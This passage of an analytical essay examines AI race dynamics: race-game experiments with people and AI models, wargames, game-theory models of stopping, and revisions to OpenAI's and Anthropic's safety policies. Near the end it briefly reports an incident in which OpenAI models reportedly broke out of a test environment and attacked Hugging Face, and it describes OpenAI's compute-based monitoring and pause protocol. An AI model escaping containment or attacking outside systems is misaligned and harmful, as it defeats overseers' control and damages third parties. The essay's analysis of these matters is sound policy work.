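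The Cairo Review also notes that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. That change may show how race talk spreads, but he could also have changed his mind because China had become a stronger competitor. Such talk came from outside the United States too. In 2017, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

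### Whether China is racing to AGI

The Cairo Review reports that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection to the military and concentrate on civilian uses. In its view, officials in Beijing know of the American theory that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China presented a network of organisations that test AI models and work on safety. This fits Mazarr's finding that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition.

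The physical evidence supports the same conclusion. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently. He suggests that China may do better at putting AI into factories, vehicles, hospitals and government offices. We would expect this pattern if China wanted AI mainly for its economy.

Each of these points has another explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too, and they are trying to build AGI. China's shortage of computing power may be due more to American export controls than to a lack of ambition. A government in a race would still have reason to test its models and talk about safety.

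Alibaba's 2025 plan for superintelligence is also direct evidence that at least one important Chinese developer wants it, though an executive may use the word to impress customers and investors. A company's plan does not show that the Chinese government has ordered a crash programme, or that the government would give up safety to finish first.

Those who take the threatening view, such as Bessent and Amodei, need not prove that Beijing has such a programme. Chinese companies could reach AGI in pursuit of ordinary profits, and the government could then take control of it. A government's aims can also change much faster than it can build data centres, so a rival that planned around its current aims might have little time to respond. This is a good reason to watch China's capability closely, but a weaker reason to assume that China is racing now, because the same argument applies to every capable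 country.

American behaviour might also bring about the change. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. According to the Cairo Review, the greatest danger may be that one government believes the other is ahead. If either is right, an American effort to gain a safe lead could provoke the hostility that was supposed to justify it.

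On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, and at least one of its large companies says it wants superintelligence. The case that its government is in an all-out race to AGI is much weaker. How much this should reassure an American official depends on how harmful the official thinks falling behind would be. With the payoffs in the earlier stag hunt, an official who thought there was a 20% chance that China was racing should favour restraint. If holding back alone were three times as harmful, the official would have to be about 93% sure that China was also holding back, and the available evidence cannot support that much confidence.

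## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

History seldom shows what a government would have done if its rival had behaved differently. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game people are playing and can watch how the players respond to each other. But the players have far less at stake than a government does.

### Safe or unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid a little more in each round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being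 the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. Choosing unsafe development in half the rounds halved that chance. The loser kept the small earnings from each round.

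Table 16 uses these rules to work out what players would earn on average if neither ever changed its choice.

Table 16. Expected points for players who make the same choice in every round

| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

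At the two higher risk levels, two players would do best if both stayed safe. But players could change their minds, and a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Players had an incentive to make that move even at the highest level, where the maximum risk was 90%. In a nine-round race, it carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised a player's expected score from 59 points to about 99.

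Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and found that they were not. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both versions, although a winner who played at that rate had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% version and a one-in-two chance in the 90% version. Each volunteer also picked one of six gambles, from very safe to very risky, and those who picked riskier gambles did not choose unsafe development more often.

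The researchers added the 10% version later, and there the rate rose to 64%. So people did respond to the danger, but only weakly.

### What went with unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not committed to in advance, show which choices went together but not what caused them.

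The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. A player who chose it half the time after a safe move by the rival would choose it about two-thirds of the time after an unsafe one. If both players behaved this way, their unsafe choices would settle at about 60%, compared with 50% if neither reacted to the other, so copying at this rate does not lead to a runaway race.

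A rival's safe move also made a safe reply more likely. The payoffs within each round favoured unsafe development, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but many players behaved as if they were in a stag hunt.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. This may be because unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many who favour those choices regardless of position.

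People who opened with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later, but this link was also not significant in the fullest analysis. In the regression the researchers planned in advance, the links with the rival's last move and with race position both narrowly missed significance. The copying result is the most convincing of the three because it was strong in every version of the main analysis.

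Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. It is also a poor model of a shared disaster, because players risked only their own setbacks and could avoid them by always choosing safe development. A country that holds back can still suffer from a rival's accident. People might copy a reckless rival more readily if holding back did not protect them, but they might also take more care if their own mistakes could kill bystanders.

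The stakes were small too. Volunteers received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. With so little to lose, they may not have cared much whether the risk was 60% or 90%, which doesn't show that a government would be equally indifferent to those odds of a catastrophe. The small stakes cast less doubt on the copying, since it occurred even when volunteers had little to fear or gain, but it could be stronger or weaker in a government.

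### AI models in the same game

If AI models played these games the way people do, researchers could use them to run thousands of races cheaply. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose it more often, between 73% and 83% of the time, and the other four chose it less often (GPT-5.4-nano 54%, Claude Opus 5 33%, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and GPT-5-nano 17%).

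Table 17 shows how five of the models responded to the level of risk. It also includes the prediction of an evolutionary model similar to the one Han and colleagues used to study regulation. The figures for people leave out the first round.

Table 17. Share of choices that were unsafe, by maximum risk

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
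| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, and did so more consistently than people. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing unsafe development after the first round almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. The evolutionary model predicts that nearly everyone switches to safe development at the highest risk, but people and most of the AI models did not come close to this. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour to the evolutionary model.

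GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, was of little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do. People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three. A simulated race between copies of one model could therefore match the human average and still leave out the reckless or unusually cautious players who may decide how a real race turns out.

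Instructions affected the models much more than personal taste for risk affected people. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models using six levels of risk tolerance, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI system's behaviour in a race may thus depend mostly on the preferences its owner gives it.

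It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Giving it the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. The seven larger or newer models may have understood the game much better, but their choices alone do not show whether they did.

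### Striking first out of fear

Unlike the race game, the game in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) has no prize, so it can test whether people attack one another out of fear alone. An attack costs the attacker a small sum and the victim a larger one, so both players do best if neither attacks. As in a stag hunt, the only selfish reason to attack is the belief that the other player is about to attack.

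If attacking costs £1, being attacked costs £10, and whoever strikes first is safe, a player should strike when it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will. Neither player gains anything by attacking, so the only reason to do it is fear that the other will attack out of the same fear. In the experiment, a substantial share of people did attack.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested whether people attack strangers out of fear or out of spite, and found that fear led its 176 participants to attack but spite did not. In both experiments, people attacked members of their own group about as often as members of another. The researchers had created these groups for the study, so this result is weak evidence about countries with a long history of rivalry. But the study does show that people can strike first without hostility, as Herz and Jervis claimed about states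 in a security dilemma.

Experiments with individuals may understate the problem for governments and companies, which decide as groups. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) write in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that earlier studies found people become greedier when they belong to a group and more afraid when they face one. Greed makes it more attractive to race while the other side holds back, and fear makes a group think it is more likely to be the only one holding back.

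Governments have ways of calming mutual fear that laboratory volunteers, who are often students, usually lack. They can talk to each other for months, send inspectors and ask specialists what a rival's actions mean. Disarmament initiatives can also help, as they did in the experiment by Plous. Although first-strike experiments are good evidence that mutual fear can be enough to start a fight, they are a poor guide to how often it would start one between governments that have the time and means to check whether it is justified.

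### Role-playing the race

Role-playing exercises give players many of those means. Players can negotiate, spy, pass laws and break promises, but the organisers can't control payoffs as exactly as they could in a laboratory.

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, four teams usually represent the United States, China and technology companies from each country. All teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

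In almost all of these games, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of delaying because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew a good deal about the dangers. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end.

Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong AI programme cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Players in MIRI's exercises also turned to sabotage, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising came away more worried about a war over AI.

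Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the best outcomes came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on thorough verification. They also came to think that a promise to respect other states' independence was often essential, because a losing side that feared for its survival felt justified in attacking. Aschenbrenner wanted America to make a similar offer after winning, but here the two sides would have to agree on the promise before either had won.

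The rules of the game explain part of this. Each team had its own conditions for winning, so a team that delayed might lose, whereas a simulated catastrophe hurt nobody. The designers deliberately set up the game so that AI would advance quickly and companies would outrun governments that did not plan ahead. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and described the results, and they filled in reports soon after playing for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles already worried about AI, and some groups met at Effective Altruism conferences.

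Players who represented China generally took safety at least as seriously as those who represented the United States. Most players were American or European, so this is evidence of how they imagine China, not of how its leaders would behave. Officials who plan for a rival also have to imagine how it would act, and an exercise can at least reveal their assumptions.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask participants to advise the American president instead of playing against a rival. Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, covering nine crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario that begins with news that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a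 threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This disagreement is direct evidence against the premise that everyone who compares the two risks will decide to race. The evidence is stronger because, in the scenario, China was already racing, which is the assumption most favourable to racing in reply.

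The disagreement shows which beliefs to watch for in real officials. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That would have left less time to check whether China could meet its deadline, or whether the American company had built what it claimed. However, advisers in a two-hour exercise face no consequences for their recommendations, and a president under public pressure might ignore advisers who favour an understanding.

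## Whether competition has loosened AI companies' safety rules

Volunteers in the race experiment often copied a rival's unsafe move. AI companies have far more at stake, and since 2023 several have published rules about when they will hold a model back. If the race weakens safety limits, we would expect companies to loosen those rules because of their rivals.

To tell whether competition loosened a safety rule, we need to know what the rule was before and after the change, when the company changed it, and whether the company cited rivals or gave another reason. The stated reason isn't proof, because a company can blame competition when it wants to drop an expensive rule, or may cite better science when it is reacting to a rival.

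### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

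OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival's actions, but it sets conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

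Requiring OpenAI to stay safer than its rival would be a weak limit on its own, because one careless developer could lead every company with a similar clause to lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. The condition about overall risk could be much stronger. If a rival's model refuses half of dangerous requests, OpenAI's refuses 99%, and the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets help 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI's model refused only 60%, that figure would rise to 70%, so the change would add a good deal of risk even though OpenAI was still the safer company. The change would add no risk if OpenAI's model failed only on requests that the rival's model would answer anyway. The clause therefore depends on a judgment about how much risk a second unsafe model adds, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

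When OpenAI's safety advisers assess whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release, they also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to announce publicly when it lowers its requirements under the clause, but not when this baseline influences an ordinary release decision.

Other parts of the revision had little to do with rivals. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change and of the clause about rivals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework also left most of its response to Critical capability for later. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

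### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the required safety procedures.

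Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times by July 2026 and still listed that month's version as current on 2 December. Table 18 draws on the policy's changelog.

Table 18. Revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

| Version | Date | Looser | Stricter | Stated reason | Reason mentions rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones | No |
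| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The old duty added needless complexity | No |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | The threats in question did not warrant it | No |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause regardless of rivals | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | A collective action problem | Yes |
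| 3.1 | April 2026 | None | States that Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Clarity | No |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request outside reviews | None given | No |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; direction unclear | None | To track the threat better | No |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer employees must see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material | Sensitive information in a growing company | No |

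Most of these changes are small, and several look like ordinary maintenance. Anthropic moved to six-month testing after finishing one round of tests three days late, and explained that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The May 2025 change is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard the same month it first put that level into effect. It said that the main danger at that level came from many people using unguarded models, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. That may be right, but a company struggling to meet its own standard on time could have given the same explanation.

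Version 3.0 was by far the largest change, and Anthropic explicitly tied it to what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry measures "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that one actor's restraint does not lower the total danger. Anthropic added that such a situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

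So Anthropic loosened the rule because it expected that a careless rival might overtake it, not because one had. In a stag hunt, that expectation is enough to end restraint. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because no event has to happen first.

Three commitments concerning competitors replaced the old one:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
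- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show the same, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments would suit a company that prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to hold back. They don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which was the most dangerous situation in the models by Armstrong and colleagues. One uncooperative competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of five competitors had an independent 90% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances,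 and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment.

The definition of "highly capable" matters too, because the commitments to delay apply only to models that meet it. In February the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic has since clarified that this means faster progress overall, not just more productive researchers. If the pace of AI progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools doubled it again, progress would look steady and the model would not count as highly capable under the July version. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend might continue, but this reading could postpone the remaining commitments even while AI does a large share of the research.

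### How far competition explains the change

In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. It had found its thresholds ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but passing did not establish that they were dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put some higher-level safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

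In a shorter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The Wall Street Journal also blamed competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that this leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

I would not treat impossible requirements as a cause separate from competition. Anthropic wrote the commitment to pause for exactly the case where it couldn't meet its own requirements. A company with no competitors could wait until someone worked out how to meet them. Waiting is unacceptable only if its drawbacks are too great, and for Anthropic the main drawback was that others would go ahead. The ambiguous thresholds are a reason more independent of competition. Even a monopolist would want to replace a rule if it couldn't tell when the rule applied,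 though it could have replaced this one with something equally strict.

People also disagree about how firm the old rule was. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He thought this could work without ironclad commitments, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic gave up less than its critics think. But rivals who believed the policy was binding have now learned that a company can drop such a commitment when it is about to become hard to keep, so they have less reason to rely on the next one.

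### Limits on military use

Google's weapons pledge limited how customers could use its AI, but not how fast the company could develop it. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that in June 2018 the company ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge came out of a dispute over Project Maven, in which the American military used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April and dozens resigned in May.

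Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* said that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. The competition it describes appears to be between countries rather than companies. Google (2026) later said the change reflected "our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", and did not mention competition in that sentence. Both explanations could be true, but the difference between them shows that a single stated reason is weak evidence of why a company changed its rules.

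Dropping the pledge let Google seek military work it had previously refused, but it did not let the company train models faster. A wish for contracts would therefore explain the change about as well as a fear of China. Google DeepMind announced an update to its rules on severe AI risks at the same time, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), so a company can give up a limit on use while still working on its protections against accidents.

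A year later, in February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department, which OpenAI said included protections on the same two subjects.

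In this case the old rule survived, even though the pressure came from a customer with the power of a government. Rivals made the threat more credible, since a department that can buy from OpenAI loses less by cutting off Anthropic. The dispute peaked in the same week that Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause, yet Anthropic defended this other limit despite considerable losses. One difference is that pausing puts a company behind in research, while refusing a military use does not. The commitment to pause also concerned a future situation, so Anthropic could change it before anyone had tested it.

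### Time for testing

A company can weaken a rule without rewriting it by giving its testers less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time for its latest models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the new o3 model. People familiar with the testing said it had become less thorough as OpenAI tried to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

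This is the most direct evidence that competition has weakened safety work, because it concerns what a company did as well as what it promised. But it relies on accounts that outsiders can't easily check, and it compares only a few models. The number of days spent on testing is also an imperfect measure, since automation might let a company find in an afternoon what used to take a month, and a company that already knows a model's close predecessor may need less time. Automation helps less, though, with dangers that nobody has yet designed a test for.

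When OpenAI announced the revised framework that month, it explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". It also planned to keep slower "deep dives" by experts. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) described the greater use of automated tests as a way to speed up product development. Faster releases need not come from competition, since a company without rivals would also like to sell a better model sooner, but such a company would have less reason to hurry the tests.

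Some tests are hard to speed up, as Anthropic found in biology. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer would face this problem even if it gave its testers all the time they asked for, unless it also slowed down development. The pace of the whole field can therefore make testing worse even if no company shortens its tests.

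The best measure would be a record, for each model, of when outside testers received it, whether they had the final version, what work they requested more time for, and when the company decided to release it. The Financial Times comparison gives a small part of such a record for two models. A longer record could show whether testing has become shorter across the industry or only at OpenAI, and whether automation has made up for the lost time.

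### Rules that became stricter

Some AI companies have added expensive safety limits during a fierce race, so competition does not only erode limits. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It said it had done this alone and at a reasonable cost.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

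Anthropic thus held back a model it could have sold widely, which counts against the idea that companies always release as fast as they can. But a seven-month lead makes it easier to hold back, so the case also fits the argument that a leader has room to be careful. The restriction applied only to sales, not research. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

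OpenAI's changes in August 2026 are stronger evidence, because they slowed its research. They followed an incident in which, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical capability in hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter isolation for risky workloads and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

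On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before reaching this level, but it had not finished doing so and was still promising the revision in August. A company can miss its own deadline in this way without announcing a looser rule.

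Laws account for some of the other additions. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it met new requirements in California and the European Union. Those requirements also apply to its competitors, which makes them easier to accept than a promise that binds only one company. Nonbinding goals can work too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months before its target date.

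### Telling the causes apart

Pressure from investors is a plausible alternative cause. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and presented this as streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but agrees that separate leaders now handle biological risk, hacking and AI self-improvement. It says they all report to its head of safety. But investors do not always reward speed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 7% when, in November, the company postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have been reacting to something else.

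Investors' influence is also hard to separate from competition, because AI companies need investment to keep up with one another. Even Amodei, who defends the race to the top, writes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real".

Dates alone also do not show whether competition or politics caused the changes. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office with a much less favourable view of AI regulation. Google dropped its weapons pledge about two weeks later, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals within three months. Any change in those months could have been a response to the new competitor or to the new administration.

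A more useful test is which rules companies loosen. If competition is the cause, they should mostly relax rules that could slow them down, and keep or add rules that take little time. If better knowledge is the cause, both kinds should change. Anthropic's record fits competition fairly well, because its 2026 revisions removed the unconditional pause and added reports, reviews and disclosures. OpenAI's record fits less well, because in August it added rules that used both time and computing power. It added them after an accident of its own and after testing a more dangerous model, when the danger had become easier to see.

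I think competition has clearly loosened some rules, especially the two that now mention rivals, but it has not caused a general collapse of limits. There is too little evidence on testing time to show how much practice has changed. Internal drafts and minutes would help, especially if they recorded what a company planned before a rival's release and what it did afterwards. Comparing companies that face the same laws and investors but have different leads would also help. Anthropic has made one such comparison possible by promising to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained. If it meets those conditions and does not delay, competition will not be the reason.

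## When rivals can slow down without an enforcer

At the Davos meeting in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. "I think so," he answered, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On another panel he said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but neither offered to slow down alone.

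According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of his joint session with Hassabis, Amodei said the obstacle to slowing down was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped selling chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". Recent work in game theory examines when two such firms could both slow down with nobody to punish the one that speeds up.

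### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, after which they can't restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a hazard, which is the chance per month or year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, so the firm that is behind adds no danger. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and both keep earning from what they have built.

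If a firm's rival has already stopped, another month of development raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. If the gain is 4% and the chance of losing everything is 3%, the firm should continue, but it should stop once that chance passes 4%.

Suppose that both firms are still developing when they reach that point, and that each would know immediately if the other stopped. If A stops, B becomes a lone firm that no longer gains from continuing, so B stops too. A can therefore end the race by itself. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B's technology stays where it is, and even then the extra profit isn't worth the danger. So A stops, and the same reasoning applies to B. Neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each firm that stops can expect the rest to follow.

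The firms still go further than they would like. Suppose that a firm's own development raises its profits by 50% a year, while its rival's development lowers them by 25%. When both develop, profits grow at 25%, so together they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 25% a year. But each firm has reason to go on until the hazard reaches 50%. If the hazard doubles every year, they continue for a year too long and add about a 30% chance of disaster. On these assumptions, Amodei and Hassabis could indeed slow down without an enforcer, but they would do so later than would be best for either of them.

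### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

The argument depends on A being able to make B stop by stopping first. If B takes a long time to notice that A has stopped, A's technology stops improving while B pulls ahead, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

When the danger is extreme, endless racing is an equilibrium only if firms take a very long time to notice that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with the same profit rates, a 10% discount rate and a constant hazard of 100% a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), this delay must average more than 15 years. With a hazard just above 50%, the threshold is about five years. If the delay is shorter, firms always stop eventually, but they hold out for a while because each wants the other to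 stop first. The time lost this way shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### Doubt about the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. The firm's trust is the probability it assigns to having a rival that would stop. In the example, each firm's prospects are worth 10 years of current profits if both stop now, about 1.2 years if both race for ever, and about 0.7 years if it stops but its rival never does.

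With low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race, and disaster is certain. With intermediate trust, two firms that would both be willing to stop may either stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, even if its rival will keep racing until it sees the firm has stopped. Table 19 applies the formulas to several delays.

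Table 19. Trust needed for restraint when the hazard is 100% a year

| Average delay before a firm sees its rival stop | Only endless racing if trust is below | A firm will stop first if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 8% | 8% |
| 1 month | 5% | 5% |

Faster detection can at first make restraint harder, since the figures in the middle column rise before they fall as the delay gets shorter. Two firms with 8.3% trust can both stop on an agreed date if the delay is longer than about 28 months. They can only race if it is between about 7 and 28 months, and restraint becomes possible again if it is shorter than 7 months.

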